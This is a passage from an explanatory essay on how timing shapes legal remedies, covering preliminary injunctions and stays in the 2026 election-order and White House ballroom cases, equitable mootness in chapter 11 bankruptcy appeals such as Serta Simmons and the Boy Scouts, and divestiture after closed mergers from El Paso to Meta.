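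A long wait for trial can cancel out the advantage a plaintiff gets from showing permanent harm. Hale's loss is the same whenever the trial takes place, but the developer's grows every month. At 33.7 months, the median time from filing to trial, *Hd* is $168,500 and Hale needs a 53 per cent chance of winning. A judge can lower that threshold by bringing the trial forward or by making Hale give security, which covers part of the developer's loss. A narrower order also helps, such as the one requiring the broadcaster Nexstar, which had bought another company, to run that company as a separate business.

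Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in the stapler case, thought the formula would confuse judges and replace the flexible judgment that injunctions require. Posner had said it was only an aid to analysis. Swygert was right that nobody can put a reliable figure on most of these quantities, particularly in suits against the government. Still, the formula helps identify what judges disagree about, because those who reach opposite results usually differ over *P* or over whose harm is permanent.

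### Too early and too late

Plaintiffs who fear permanent harm have good reason to sue early, but a court may then hold that nothing has happened to them yet. In the Supreme Court case *Trump v. California* (2026), 23 states and the District of Columbia sued four days after President Trump signed an executive order on elections on 31 March. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of adult citizens in each state. It also directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting officials who gave ballots to ineligible voters, and the Postal Service to propose new rules for postal ballots.

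On 25 June a trial judge barred the government from carrying out these parts of the order in the plaintiff states for the November elections. The Supreme Court stayed that injunction on 24 August, over three dissents, because the states had probably sued too soon. The majority reasoned that the states lacked standing because the order was an instruction from the president to his subordinates and required nothing of the states. Their claims also failed the ripeness rule, which bars courts from deciding a dispute that has not yet taken definite shape. When they sued, nobody knew whether the Postal Service would propose a rule, how it would respond to comments, or whether a final rule would follow and harm the states.

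The Postal Service had proposed a rule on 2 June, but the majority measured standing at the date of filing. The states had already spent money on preparations. The majority answered that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a speculative threat, and that the states could challenge a final rule if it harmed them. By then the election was ten weeks away.

Justice Jackson, dissenting, considered this alongside *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), which discourages federal judges from changing election rules shortly before a vote. Courts could already reject a challenge as too late, and now they could also reject it as too early. The government decides when to propose a rule and when to make it final, so it can leave challengers very little time between too early and too late. Trump's order set 29 July as the date for a final rule, and states would begin posting ballots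 in late August. Earlier in 2026, in *Bost v. Illinois*, the Court had warned lower courts against pushing election disputes towards election day.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the government was arguing both sides. It said that it might never carry out the order when it disputed standing, but that it needed to carry out the order before November when it claimed irreparable harm.

Waiting for a final rule usually makes sense, because agencies change or abandon their proposals. It works badly when a rule and the event it governs are only weeks apart. The states' claim would become ripe at about the time *Purcell* made judges reluctant to act on it.

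### Orders that protect only the plaintiffs

An injunction that comes in time may still not protect people who did not sue. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were both there unlawfully. Three trial judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress had probably not given federal courts the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not parties to the case. A judge can give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if that also helps others, but cannot order more than that. The Court did not rule on whether the citizenship order was lawful.

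Other ways to protect large groups remain. The Court did not rule out class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, and it left open whether judges can set aside an unlawful agency rule for everyone. Within two weeks, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them.

The limit makes little difference to a demolition, because an order that saves the building for one plaintiff saves it for everyone. It matters when the government does the same thing to thousands of people, because the government can finish with those who have not sued while the case is pending.

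### Is a government harmed whenever a court stops it?

A government that asks for a stay must show irreparable harm, and judges disagree about whether losing the power to act is enough. In *Maryland v. King* (2012), Chief Justice Roberts temporarily suspended a ruling against a state law on collecting DNA. He wrote, in a much-quoted argument, that a state suffers a form of irreparable injury any time a court stops it from carrying out a statute enacted by its people's representatives. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court extended similar reasoning to an executive order. It reasoned that an injunction that exceeds a court's power improperly intrudes on another branch of government, and it treated that intrusion as irreparable harm.

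In *Trump v. California* the Supreme Court applied this to an injunction that already covered only the plaintiff states and one election. Jackson replied that an injunction can harm a president only if it stops something the law allows, and that the government had not tried to show that the president's order was lawful. The majority said it did not have to, because a government can suffer irreparable harm from an error about the court's jurisdiction even if its policy later turns out to be unlawful.

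This makes the two most important parts of the *Nken* test overlap almost completely. A government that will probably win on standing has also nearly proved irreparable harm, because the harm is being enjoined by a court without jurisdiction. Jackson's approach has a similar weakness, since it makes the harm depend on whether the policy is lawful, which the court has not yet decided.

The majority's better argument was about timing. If the government was right, a victory after November would come too late for the 2026 elections, so its loss would be as permanent as the states'. Jackson thought the government had inflicted this harm on itself, because its order had created the tight schedule.

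The government does not always win these applications. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Court refused to let it deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while the case continued.

### The ballroom

The National Trust's injunction against the White House ballroom never took effect. Stays by Judge Leon, the D.C. Circuit and Chief Justice Roberts kept it continuously on hold until the full Supreme Court stayed it on 31 August.

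According to Dezeen, demolition of the East Wing began on 20 October 2025 and was complete by the 24th, although the Supreme Court's majority dated its completion to December. Either way, the dispute was about what could be built in its place, and the government's account of that changed during the case.

| Period | What the courts did | What the government told them |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Leon refused a restraining order on the 17th | The suit was premature, and nothing underground would be irreversible |
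| January and February 2026 | Leon refused a first preliminary injunction on 26 February | The underground work was independent of the ballroom and did not fix its design |
| March and April | The Trust asked again on 5 March; Leon granted an injunction on the 31st; the D.C. Circuit stayed it on 17 April | The ballroom and the security facilities beneath it were inseparable |
| August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction on the 7th; the Supreme Court stayed it on the 31st | The superstructure was "beyond the point of return" |

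The last phrase comes from a statement to the Supreme Court by Joshua Fisher, the White House director of management and administration. Fisher said workers had placed 80 per cent of the project's steel reinforcement and poured the concrete, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. PBS reported that crews were working 20 hours a day. Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Preservation group urges Supreme Court to suspend Trump's White House ballroom project* that the Trust's lawyers accused the government of trying to "outrun judicial review".

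The Trust based its standing on one of its members, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who regularly walks past the White House and writes about the city's buildings. The D.C. Circuit accepted, two to one, that the 90,000-square-foot ballroom would permanently spoil a view she studied and enjoyed. The National Park Service had itself predicted "permanent adverse impacts" on the grounds. The judges also noted that the government had never promised to remove the ballroom if it lost.

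In a 2019 case about electricity towers in Virginia, the defendants avoided a preliminary injunction by arguing that they could take the towers down later. Once the towers were up, the defendants argued that removing them would be wasteful and disruptive.

The judges gave the government's security concerns little weight. Leon's injunction allowed all the underground work and anything above ground that was strictly necessary to protect it. The ballroom would not be finished for about two years, so the site needed other protection in the meantime. The government had also created the danger itself by demolishing the East Wing and digging a pit.

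In an unsigned opinion from which Roberts dissented, the Supreme Court's majority thought that Hoagland probably had no standing. It described her injury as distaste for the "scale," "height," and "massing" of a building, and the Court had repeatedly held that offence or disagreement is not a concrete injury. Almost every government project offends somebody, so if offence were enough, nearly any citizen could challenge nearly any government act. The majority distinguished *Laidlaw*, the river pollution case, because the plaintiffs there had given up fishing and swimming. Hoagland's expertise did not help her, because standing does not depend on how much a person cares or knows about the subject.

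On harm, the majority began with the point from *CASA* that the trial judge had probably exceeded his authority. It then relied on sworn statements from the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Secret Service, among others. The secretary of the army said the ballroom's height and mass were "crucial" for shielding the military installation beneath it. Other officials said delay would impair the Secret Service's work and give foreign spies more time to study the site. A half-built superstructure might also become unsafe. The majority weighed all this against one woman's displeasure at a view, and it cited *Winter*, where the Navy's needs had outweighed an interest in whales.

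Roberts, joined by the three liberal justices, began with a statute that the majority had left aside, which forbids any building on federal parkland in Washington without the "express authority of Congress". Congress had approved only $2.475 million for maintenance and safety work. On standing, he cited the Court's statement in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that harm to a plaintiff's "mere esthetic interests" is enough. The Court had also accepted that wanting to look at a particular crocodile is an interest the law protects. Roberts saw no reason to treat wanting to look at the White House differently, because people enjoy a historic building mainly by looking at it. Hoagland's decades of work on historic buildings and her regular visits made her more than a taxpayer with an opinion.

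He dealt with national security in a footnote. The government had told the trial judge that the underground facilities were independent of the ballroom, and the injunction allowed both those facilities and the work needed to protect them.

Molly Roberts (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision*, calls the majority's reasoning circular, and her argument about standing is stronger than the majority's. The majority was right to worry about how far standing would extend, but Hoagland's profession and habits offered a workable limit, and the majority did not explain why an interest in looking at an animal should count for more. It also relied on the claim that the project was a single whole without addressing the government's earlier assurances to the contrary.

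In Posner's terms, the two courts disagreed about every quantity. The D.C. Circuit thought that the Trust would probably win, that its harm was permanent and that the injunction would do the government little harm. The Supreme Court's majority thought that the Trust would probably lose, that its harm barely counted and that the harm to the government was grave. Some of the harm to the government had grown with the building. Stopping work on an empty site leaves no unfinished superstructure, so each floor the government added made an injunction harder to justify.

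Axios' *Supreme Court allows Trump's ballroom construction to proceed* (2026) said the ruling was likely the final word on the project. The National Trust for Historic Preservation's *Statement on U.S. Supreme Court Decision* stressed that the justices had not decided whether the ballroom was legal and said the Trust would keep fighting. In September the Trust launched a legal defence fund, according to ABC News' *Preservation group launches legal defense fund as it battles Trump over ballroom* (2026).

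Some people have proposed that Congress sue instead, which might avoid the problem with Hoagland's standing. Molly Roberts thinks any ruling on the ballroom's legality would probably still come too late. If the justices decline to hear the government's appeal, Leon's injunction will take effect for the first time. But the government had 90 days from the August judgment to file its petition, and PBS reported that the frame was due to be finished in November.

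## Why do appeal courts leave a carried-out bankruptcy plan in place?

The progress of the White House ballroom made an injunction harder to justify, but it did not end the lawsuit. In a corporate bankruptcy, a company can end its opponents' appeal by carrying out its reorganisation plan quickly. An appeal court may refuse to hear a challenge to a plan the company has already carried out because reversing it would be unfair, even though the court could still give some relief. Judges call this equitable mootness.

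### From confirmation to closing

A company that cannot pay its debts can keep trading under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code while it negotiates a plan that sets what each group of creditors will receive. The creditors vote in classes, and a bankruptcy judge holds a hearing on whether the plan meets the Code's requirements. The judge can confirm the plan over the opposition of some classes if it treats them fairly and at least one class whose rights it reduces has accepted it. A confirmed plan binds everyone, including creditors who voted against it. The company can then take out new loans, issue shares and start paying creditors. These steps may take only days if the lenders are ready and no regulator has to approve the deal.

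An appeal is much slower than putting a plan into effect. Hunt (2024) explains in *On Bankruptcy Appeals* that a confirmation order is automatically on hold for 14 days, which is also how long objectors have to appeal, but the plan's supporters routinely ask the judge to waive the hold. The appeal normally goes to a district court and then to a court of appeals. In the bankruptcy of the mattress maker Serta Simmons, the objectors went straight to the court of appeals and still waited about a year and a half for a decision.

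An objector who wants to delay the plan needs a stay, and courts generally decide whether to grant one using the four-part test from *Nken v. Holder*. The request normally goes first to the judge who has just confirmed the plan, and judges rarely grant it. Hunt reports that most courts do not treat the risk of losing the appeal to equitable mootness as irreparable harm in itself. The court may also require a bond. In the bankruptcy of the Tribune media company, one objector turned down a stay that required a bond. The Third Circuit counted the refusal against the objector when dismissing the appeal, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Postscript on Equitable Mootness* (2015).

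Without a stay, the company soon reaches substantial consummation. Under the Code, this means that the company has transferred substantially all the property the plan required it to transfer, the reorganised company has taken over the business, and payments to creditors have begun. Hunt says that a first payment to creditors is usually enough to prove substantial consummation.

### How the doctrine spread

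Most accounts trace the doctrine to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *In re Roberts Farms* (1981). Instead of properly asking for a stay, the objectors had asked the district court for a writ forbidding the bankruptcy judge to carry out the plan, a step the Ninth Circuit called "a procedural monstrosity". By the time of the appeal, so many transactions depended on the plan that reversing it would "knock the props out from under" them. The court added that objectors must diligently pursue a stay, if necessary by applying to a Supreme Court justice, when their failure to do so would make a reversal unfair.

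On the first point, the court relied on *Mills v. Green*, the case of the South Carolina voter. In an article in the Southeastern Bankruptcy Law Institute's *Equitable Mootness* (2022), the law professor Bruce Markell finds this odd, because Mills had lost a political right, whereas reorganisations decide who gets how much money.

Other circuits developed their own versions and, according to Hunt, extended them to objectors who had done everything they could to get a stay. The Third Circuit adopted the doctrine in *In re Continental Airlines* (1996) by seven votes to six. Samuel Alito, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, objected that the majority was refusing to hear live appeals in which courts "can plainly provide relief". Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit had already rejected the doctrine's name, because being unable to change an outcome is very different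 from being unwilling to.

The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that every circuit with jurisdiction over bankruptcy appeals has recognised some version of the doctrine. That may be slightly too strong, since the Eighth Circuit said in 2021 that neither it nor the Supreme Court had expressly adopted the doctrine. Jones Day's *Equitable Mootness Does Not Bar an Appeal in a Chapter 7 Case* (2023) reports that the Sixth Circuit refused that year to apply it to a chapter 7 case, in which a trustee sells off the debtor's property and there is no reorganised business to protect.

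### Three tests

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, is the hardest on objectors. Once a company has substantially consummated its plan, the court presumes that the appeal is equitably moot. Selendy Gay's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Confirmation Appeal as Equitably Moot* (2025) sets out what an objector must then prove, under five factors named after the *Chateaugay* case:

- the court can still order some effective relief;
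- the relief will not affect the company's re-emergence as a viable business;
- it will not unravel intricate transactions or leave the bankruptcy court with an unmanageable situation;
- the people it would hurt had notice of the appeal; and
- the objector diligently sought a stay, if failing to do so would make a reversal unfair.

An objector has to satisfy all five conditions. In *307 Assets* (2025), the company Sei Insieme had tried to stop the sale of a property and had asked for more time to object to the debtor's plan. It never sought a stay of the confirmation order itself, and argued that a request would have been futile. The Second Circuit held that the company had to try anyway, and upheld the dismissal of its appeal. The court also thought that a reversal would unravel the plan, and it found too little evidence that the people affected knew about the appeal. The decision is not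 binding in later cases.

An objector can ask for a stay and still fail this test. In the bankruptcy of the telecoms company Windstream, U.S. Bank represented holders of more than $1 billion in bonds who would receive nothing. O'Melveny's *The Supreme Court Signals It May Be Time to Address the Equitable* (2023) recounts that the bankruptcy judge refused a stay because the bank had not shown irreparable harm. The district court then refused to speed up the appeal, and the plan took effect. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the appeal, partly because the bank had not been diligent in seeking a stay. The bank argued that it could not have shown irreparable harm sooner because the plan needed months of regulatory approvals before it could close, but the court would not consider this argument because the bank had not raised it in the district court.

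The presumption can be overcome. ABI reported that a shareholder did so in *LightSquared* (2016) because the court could award damages, "even as little as one dollar", without disturbing the completed deal.

The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, has a more open test. If the company has substantially consummated the plan, the court considers whether relief would "fatally scramble the plan" or significantly harm outsiders who justifiably relied on it. In *Tribune*, the court dismissed the appeal of the objector who had refused the bond, because the objector was challenging the most important part of the plan. But it allowed a second appeal, from creditors who argued that the plan had given another class money they were entitled to by contract. The court could correct that mistake without changing the rest of the plan, and the other class could not justifiably rely on money it had no right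 to.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, considers whether the objector obtained a stay, whether the company has substantially consummated the plan, and whether relief would affect the plan's success or the rights of people not before the court. In practice, the last question can outweigh the other two. A group of lenders to ConvergeOne, a software company, complained that the majority of lenders had kept a profitable investment opportunity for themselves. Judge Andrew Hanen refused the group a stay, and the plan went ahead. But in October 2024 he declined to dismiss their appeal, ABI reported, because he could order the majority to sell them some of the new shares.

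### Sales to good-faith buyers

Congress has itself protected some finished transactions. Under section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code, if a court authorises a company to sell or lease property and nobody obtains a stay, a later reversal does not affect the validity of the deal, provided the buyer acted in good faith. A buyer who knew about the appeal can still qualify. Unlike equitable mootness, this rule limits how a reversal can affect the buyer but does not stop the appeal court from deciding whether the authorisation was wrong.

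The Supreme Court explained the difference in a dispute over a shop lease. When the retailer Sears went bankrupt, it sold a company called Transform most of its assets and the right to choose who would take over its lease at the Mall of America. Transform chose one of its own subsidiaries. The landlord, MOAC, objected that Sears had not given adequate assurance that the new tenant would meet its obligations. MOAC also asked for a stay, because it feared that section 363(m) would make an appeal pointless. The bankruptcy judge refused, partly because Transform had promised not to rely on that section.

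Sears assigned the lease, and MOAC won its appeal in the district court. Transform then relied on section 363(m) after all, arguing that the section took away the court's jurisdiction and that nobody can waive a limit on jurisdiction. The district judge was "appalled", according to O'Melveny, but felt bound by precedent to dismiss the appeal.

In *MOAC Mall Holdings LLC v. Transform Holdco LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Transform's argument, holding that section 363(m) is an ordinary protection for buyers, which a buyer can waive. Transform also argued that the case was moot because there was no legal way left to get the lease back. Citing *Chafin*, the Court replied that MOAC was asking for ordinary appellate relief and that lower courts should first decide whether any remedy was left.

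O'Melveny thought the decision suggested the justices were ready to narrow equitable mootness. But they had not ruled on that doctrine, and later in 2023 they declined to hear the Windstream case.

### The Boy Scouts

Section 363(m) can protect much more than a lease. The Boy Scouts of America filed for bankruptcy in 2020 because of thousands of sexual abuse claims. Under its plan, insurers bought back the policies they had sold it, and the money went into a trust for the victims. In return, the victims lost their right to sue the insurers, whether or not they agreed, as Jones Day's *Third Circuit Largely Upholds Order Confirming Boy Scouts Chapter 11 Plan* (2025) explains. Some victims appealed, and while their appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that bankruptcy courts cannot release claims against outsiders in this way without the claimants'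 consent.

The victims still lost in the Third Circuit in May 2025. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the court, accepted that no court could confirm the plan if the Boy Scouts proposed it today, and she called the result "a bitter pill to swallow". But section 363(m) protected the buyback because it was a sale of property and nobody had obtained a stay.

Some insurers that had not joined the settlement also appealed, and Krause had to decide whether their appeals were equitably moot. According to ABI, the insurers that had settled had paid $200 million into the trust and put another $1.4 billion in escrow, where a third party holds it until certain conditions are met. Local scout councils had handed over $439 million, and about 5,500 victims had received a total of $18.5 million. This amounted to substantial consummation. But the appealing insurers wanted only small changes that would not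 endanger the plan, so Krause heard their appeals. One insurer lost because the plan already protected its rights. The others won back their claims against the insurers that had settled.

Krause criticised the doctrine even as she applied it. She noted that her court had adopted it by a slim margin. She also noted that Congress had taken "great care" to define when appellate remedies are unavailable, in section 363(m) and a similar section on loans. She listed four times between 2016 and 2023 that the Supreme Court had declined to consider the doctrine. In a footnote, she left open whether the victims' appeals would have been equitably moot, since nearly $1.5 billion was still in escrow and could be recovered.

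Judge Marjorie Rendell reached the same result by opposite reasoning. ABI reported that she thought the victims' appeals were equitably moot but that section 363(m) did not apply to them. The victims would have lost under either judge's approach, even though most of the insurers' money had not yet reached anyone.

### Serta Simmons

The Serta Simmons case is the clearest example of a court correcting a plan without undoing it. In 2016 the company borrowed about $1.95 billion from a group of lenders, who agreed to share repayments in proportion to what each was owed. The contract made an exception for "open market purchases" of the debt.

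In June 2020, Serta made a deal with lenders who held a narrow majority of its loans. They lent it another $200 million and exchanged their old loans for new ones that Serta would repay before anyone else's. About $992 million of the old loans had already ranked first, and these became $734 million of new debt. The excluded lenders now ranked behind more than $1 billion of new debt. Serta also gave the participating lenders an indemnity, promising to reimburse them if a court made them pay damages over the exchange.

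Some excluded lenders had sued to block the deal, but a New York judge refused a preliminary injunction. Silbert and Jones, Serta's lawyers, told the Supreme Court in *Brief in Opposition* that these lenders had themselves proposed a similar exchange that would have favoured them.

Serta filed for bankruptcy in January 2023. The bankruptcy judge ruled that the exchange was an open market purchase, and then confirmed a plan that included a new version of the indemnity. *Brief in Opposition* (Brunstad, Brilliant and Shanmugam, 2025), written by lawyers for the plan's opponents, reports that a company director had testified that the indemnity might cost close to a billion dollars and would "clearly imperil the company". The opponents asked the bankruptcy court, the district court and the Fifth Circuit for a stay, and all three refused. Serta then issued new shares, took out hundreds of millions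 of dollars in new loans and paid many of its creditors.

By the time the Fifth Circuit decided the appeal on 31 December 2024, the opponents wanted it to remove the indemnity, and nobody was asking it to unwind the plan. The participating lenders argued that removing the indemnity would be unfair, because they had supported the plan in exchange for it and could not now renegotiate. They also argued that reopening the whole plan would wreak havoc, so in their view the court could grant no remedy.

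The Fifth Circuit replied that this reasoning would "effectively abolish appellate review of even clearly unlawful provisions". The lenders who benefited from the indemnity were sophisticated, were parties to the appeal and could have foreseen losing it. The Code disallows this kind of contingent claim for reimbursement and requires equal treatment within a class, so the court struck out the indemnity and left the rest of the plan in place. It also held that the 2020 exchange had not been an open market purchase, and sent the excluded lenders' contract claims back for trial. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

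On 7 July 2026 Judge Christopher Lopez ruled that the participating lenders had broken the promise to share, and he based the damages on the $734 million of new debt. McDonald Hopkins' *Texas bankruptcy court awards over $400 million to excluded lenders* explains that the lenders who sued held $895 million of the $1.887 billion in first-ranking loans, or 47.4 per cent, which entitled them to about $348 million. Lopez awarded less, $261.13 million, apparently because some participating lenders had settled or left the case and he did not make the others cover their shares. Interest at 9 per cent a year from June 2020 added $142 million.

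The participating lenders no longer have the indemnity and have to pay this themselves, each according to its holdings. Proskauer reported that Lopez wrote that "sophisticated parties accepted the litigation risk". But nobody unwound the exchange or the reorganisation. Serta had cancelled the old loans in 2020, its new shareholders kept their shares, and the excluded lenders never regained first priority for repayment.

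### Is the doctrine justified?

The best argument for equitable mootness is that a company leaving bankruptcy needs new money, and investors would demand a higher return, or refuse to invest, if a court might undo the plan a year later. A reversal would also hurt suppliers, employees and new shareholders who had no part in the dispute. *Equitable Mootness Doctrine Persists in Bankruptcy Appeals* (Elberg, Van Gelder and Liberi, 2017) stresses the finality the doctrine gives to confirmation orders. Waiting for the appeal is not always safe, because after a delay there might be "nothing left to reorganize" (Frost, 2019, *Pragmatism vs. Principle*).

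Critics answer that Congress gave the courts power over these appeals and expected the courts to decide them. Boltz, in *Law Review*, reproduces the summary of an article by Jonathan Seymour, who argues that bankruptcy courts are constitutional only because judges with life tenure supervise them. Equitable mootness weakens that supervision, because a bankruptcy judge who confirms a plan and then refuses a stay can in effect prevent any review of it.

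The doctrine also gives a plan's supporters a reason to carry it out quickly. In a 2015 opinion, Krause wrote that a motion to dismiss the appeal had become "part of the Plan", and that supporters "now rush to implement" the plan to benefit from the doctrine. Hunt adds that this hurts creditors who never appeal, because a creditor cannot use the threat of an appeal to negotiate better terms if everyone expects the appeal to fail.

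There does not seem to be a published count of how often courts dismiss appeals under the doctrine. Hunt calls dismissal "the norm" when objectors have no stay, but gives no figures. A count of dismissals would also miss the creditors who settled for less or gave up because they expected to lose. Cleary Gottlieb's *In Serta Case, Fifth Circuit Doubles Down On Limitation Of Equitable Mootness* (2025) describes a trend towards a narrower doctrine, though *307 Assets*, decided nine months after *Serta*, suggests that the trend has not reached New York.

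The defence is a good reason to leave most of a plan's transactions alone, but a much weaker reason for refusing to decide whether the plan was lawful. A court can rule on that and still choose a remedy that does little damage, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Serta*. A commentator for ABI argues that appeal courts should always rule on the merits and let the bankruptcy judge work out what remedy is left. But *Serta* was an unusually easy case for a narrow remedy, because the appeal concerned a single clause and the people who benefited from it were in court. In the Boy Scouts case, by contrast, the release was what the insurers had paid for. Abolishing equitable mootness would not have saved the victims' appeal in that case, because section 363(m) would still have blocked it.

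Some critics would therefore make stays easier to get. Markell proposes that objectors apply directly to the court that will hear the appeal and not have to post a bond. Hunt would require a stay whenever the appeal is not frivolous and the objector would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, including a substantial likelihood of equitable mootness. A stay would protect the appeal, but the delay could ruin a fragile company, and a creditor with a weak case could demand a high price for dropping it. Hearing these appeals faster would carry less risk, but judges would have to agree to it, and in the Windstream case the district court refused.

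## Can a merger be taken apart after it has closed?

Completing a bankruptcy plan can be enough to end an appeal against it, but closing a merger does not by itself prevent a court from undoing it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a purchase whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Even after a deal has closed, the usual remedy is divestiture, the forced sale or separation of the acquired business. In *United States v. du Pont* (1961), the Supreme Court called divestiture "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure".

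Du Pont's purchase of a large block of shares in General Motors was fairly easy to undo because Du Pont, a chemicals company, could sell the shares without touching a factory. But most buyers take over a whole company and start combining it with their own.

### What changes after closing

At closing, the buyer pays and becomes the owner. Some contracts change hands or lapse the same day. When the broadcaster Nexstar bought its rival Tegna in March 2026, Nexstar's agreements with certain pay-TV distributors replaced Tegna's, as PYMNTS reported. When a judge later wanted Tegna to run independently, Tegna no longer had its own terms with some of its main customers.

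Other changes take months. The buyer dismisses one of the two finance departments, moves both payrolls onto one computer system and closes the older of two factories. These steps save money, which is often why the companies merged, but they also remove what the acquired business would need to survive alone. The buyer's managers also learn the other company's prices and plans, and no judge can make them forget what they learned, as with the Church of Scientology's tapes.

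A judge who orders a sale can't guarantee that a suitable buyer will come forward. A competitor might pay the most, but selling to one could harm competition again, and a newcomer might fail. Judges therefore prefer to order the sale of a business that is already operating. The California Department of Justice's *Answering Brief of State Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026), filed in the Nexstar case, quotes a 2017 decision explaining that such a business has a better chance because it already has staff, customer lists, information systems and managers.

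### The record before 1976

For most of the twentieth century, companies did not have to tell the government about a merger in advance. Officials might learn of it from a newspaper, and by the time they sued, the companies had often combined.

In *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (1969), the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 merger cases in which the government had obtained some relief. He judged each remedy by whether it had re-established an independent company able to compete, and at least three-quarters failed that test or fell well short of it. Some orders let the buyer keep the most valuable assets, and others let it sell to a company that was already large in the same industry.

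The most notorious case involved El Paso Natural Gas, the only company bringing gas into California from other states. In 1957 it acquired nearly all the shares of Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had been trying to sell gas in California, and the Justice Department sued that July. El Paso then asked the Federal Power Commission to approve a full merger. The antitrust suit was on hold while the commission considered the request, and the companies merged on the last day of 1959.

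The Supreme Court set aside the commission's approval in 1962. Two years later it held that the acquisition was unlawful and told the trial court to order divestiture "without delay". The trial court approved a plan, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1967 because the new company would have been too weak to compete in California. El Paso gave up the acquired pipeline business in 1974, 17 years after the government sued and ten years after the Supreme Court called for divestiture.

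El Paso was a standard example when Congress took up the problem. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and then wait, usually for 30 days. If either agency wants to look more closely, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies must wait another 30 days after they comply. The size threshold for notification rises each year and is now over $130 million.

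The agencies can therefore ask a judge for an injunction while there are still two companies. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) provides evidence that this matters. In 2001 Congress raised the notification threshold to $50 million, which exempted many smaller deals. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and the number of such deals between competitors rose sharply. The agencies could still have challenged them after closing, but this evidently did little to deter companies.

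An agency that lets the Act's waiting period expire has not approved the merger and can still sue after it closes. The merger notice is confidential and goes only to the two federal agencies, so customers and most states have no right to see it. Washington and Colorado began requiring some companies to send them copies in 2025.

### Later attempts

| Purchase | Closed | Separated | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
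| Craftmaster, by JELD-WEN | October 2012 | January 2025 | 12 years |
| Giphy, by Facebook | May 2020 | June 2023 | 3 years |
| Grail, by Illumina | August 2021 | June 2024 | 2 years 10 months |
| Instagram and WhatsApp, by Facebook | 2012 and 2014 | Not separated | The FTC lost in November 2025 |

JELD-WEN makes doors and doorskins, the moulded panels that form the faces of cheap interior doors. Its purchase of Craftmaster reduced the number of American doorskin makers from three to two. The Justice Department reviewed the deal and did not oppose it. Steves and Sons, a family firm in Texas that bought doorskins from JELD-WEN, sued in 2016, complaining of higher prices and worse quality. In 2018 a jury found the merger unlawful, and the judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell the Craftmaster factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania.

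In *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring JELD-WEN to sell a factory it had acquired in a merger. Lawyers generally describe this as the first divestiture that a private plaintiff had won at trial. Judge Allison Rushing, concurring, warned that divestiture becomes "decidedly more complex" once two companies have combined. It was possible here because the factory was still running and made a distinct product, but almost four more years passed before Woodgrain bought it for $115 million.

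Britain reached a result faster with Facebook's purchase of Giphy, a library of short looping images that people add to messages. British law does not require companies to notify mergers, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order a buyer to run the acquired business separately while it investigates, which American lawyers call a hold-separate order. The CMA imposed one within weeks, and in October 2021 it fined Facebook £50.5 million for refusing to report properly on its compliance. The next month the CMA ordered the company, by then called Meta, to sell Giphy. A tribunal upheld most of the decision but found a procedural fault, so the CMA reconsidered and ordered the sale again in October 2022.

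Shutterstock, a picture agency, paid $53 million for Giphy, which had cost Facebook $315 million. Advertising markets had fallen in the meantime, so the CMA's order was not the only cause of the loss. The CMA had objected to the merger partly because Giphy was developing an advertising business that might have competed with Facebook's. Facebook closed that business when it bought Giphy, so the sale made Giphy independent of Facebook again but did not restore the potential competitor.

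Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, bought Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests, while the FTC and the European Commission were still reviewing the deal. The Commission required Illumina to hold Grail separate, prohibited the merger in 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for closing early. The FTC also ordered a divestiture. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit found substantial evidence that the merger would harm competition, but told the FTC to reconsider part of its analysis. Two days later Illumina announced that it would divest Grail, and it went on to give most of Grail's shares to its own shareholders. Little had to be undone, because Grail had kept operating as a separate company throughout.

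The FTC waited far longer to challenge Facebook, now Meta. It had reviewed the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp when they happened and let both proceed, then sued in December 2020 to have them separated. After a trial in 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently held a monopoly, whether or not it had held one in the past. He found that the FTC had not done so, because people were by then spending much of their time on TikTok and YouTube. He therefore never had to decide how to separate the services. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

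### How divested businesses fare

The FTC has twice studied what happened to businesses it made companies sell. *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (1999) covered 37 divestitures from the early 1990s and found that 28 of the buyers were operating successfully. Buyers of a complete business succeeded in 19 of 22 cases, but buyers of selected assets, such as a factory or a patent, succeeded in only 9 of 15. *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017) found that every sale of a complete business had succeeded, compared with about 70 per cent of sales of selected assets.

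The FTC was assessing its own work, and most of these sales came from settlements in which companies agreed to sell assets so they could complete a larger merger. A business that a court separates from an unwilling owner after years of integration probably does worse. Even sales under settlements can fail badly. In 2015 Haggen, a grocery chain with 18 shops, bought 146 more that Albertsons and Safeway had to sell before they could merge. Haggen filed for bankruptcy within the year, and Albertsons bought some of the shops back.

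These results support keeping the acquired company whole until a court decides what to do with it. Nexstar is the most important current test of whether a judge can order this after a merger has closed.

### Nexstar and Tegna

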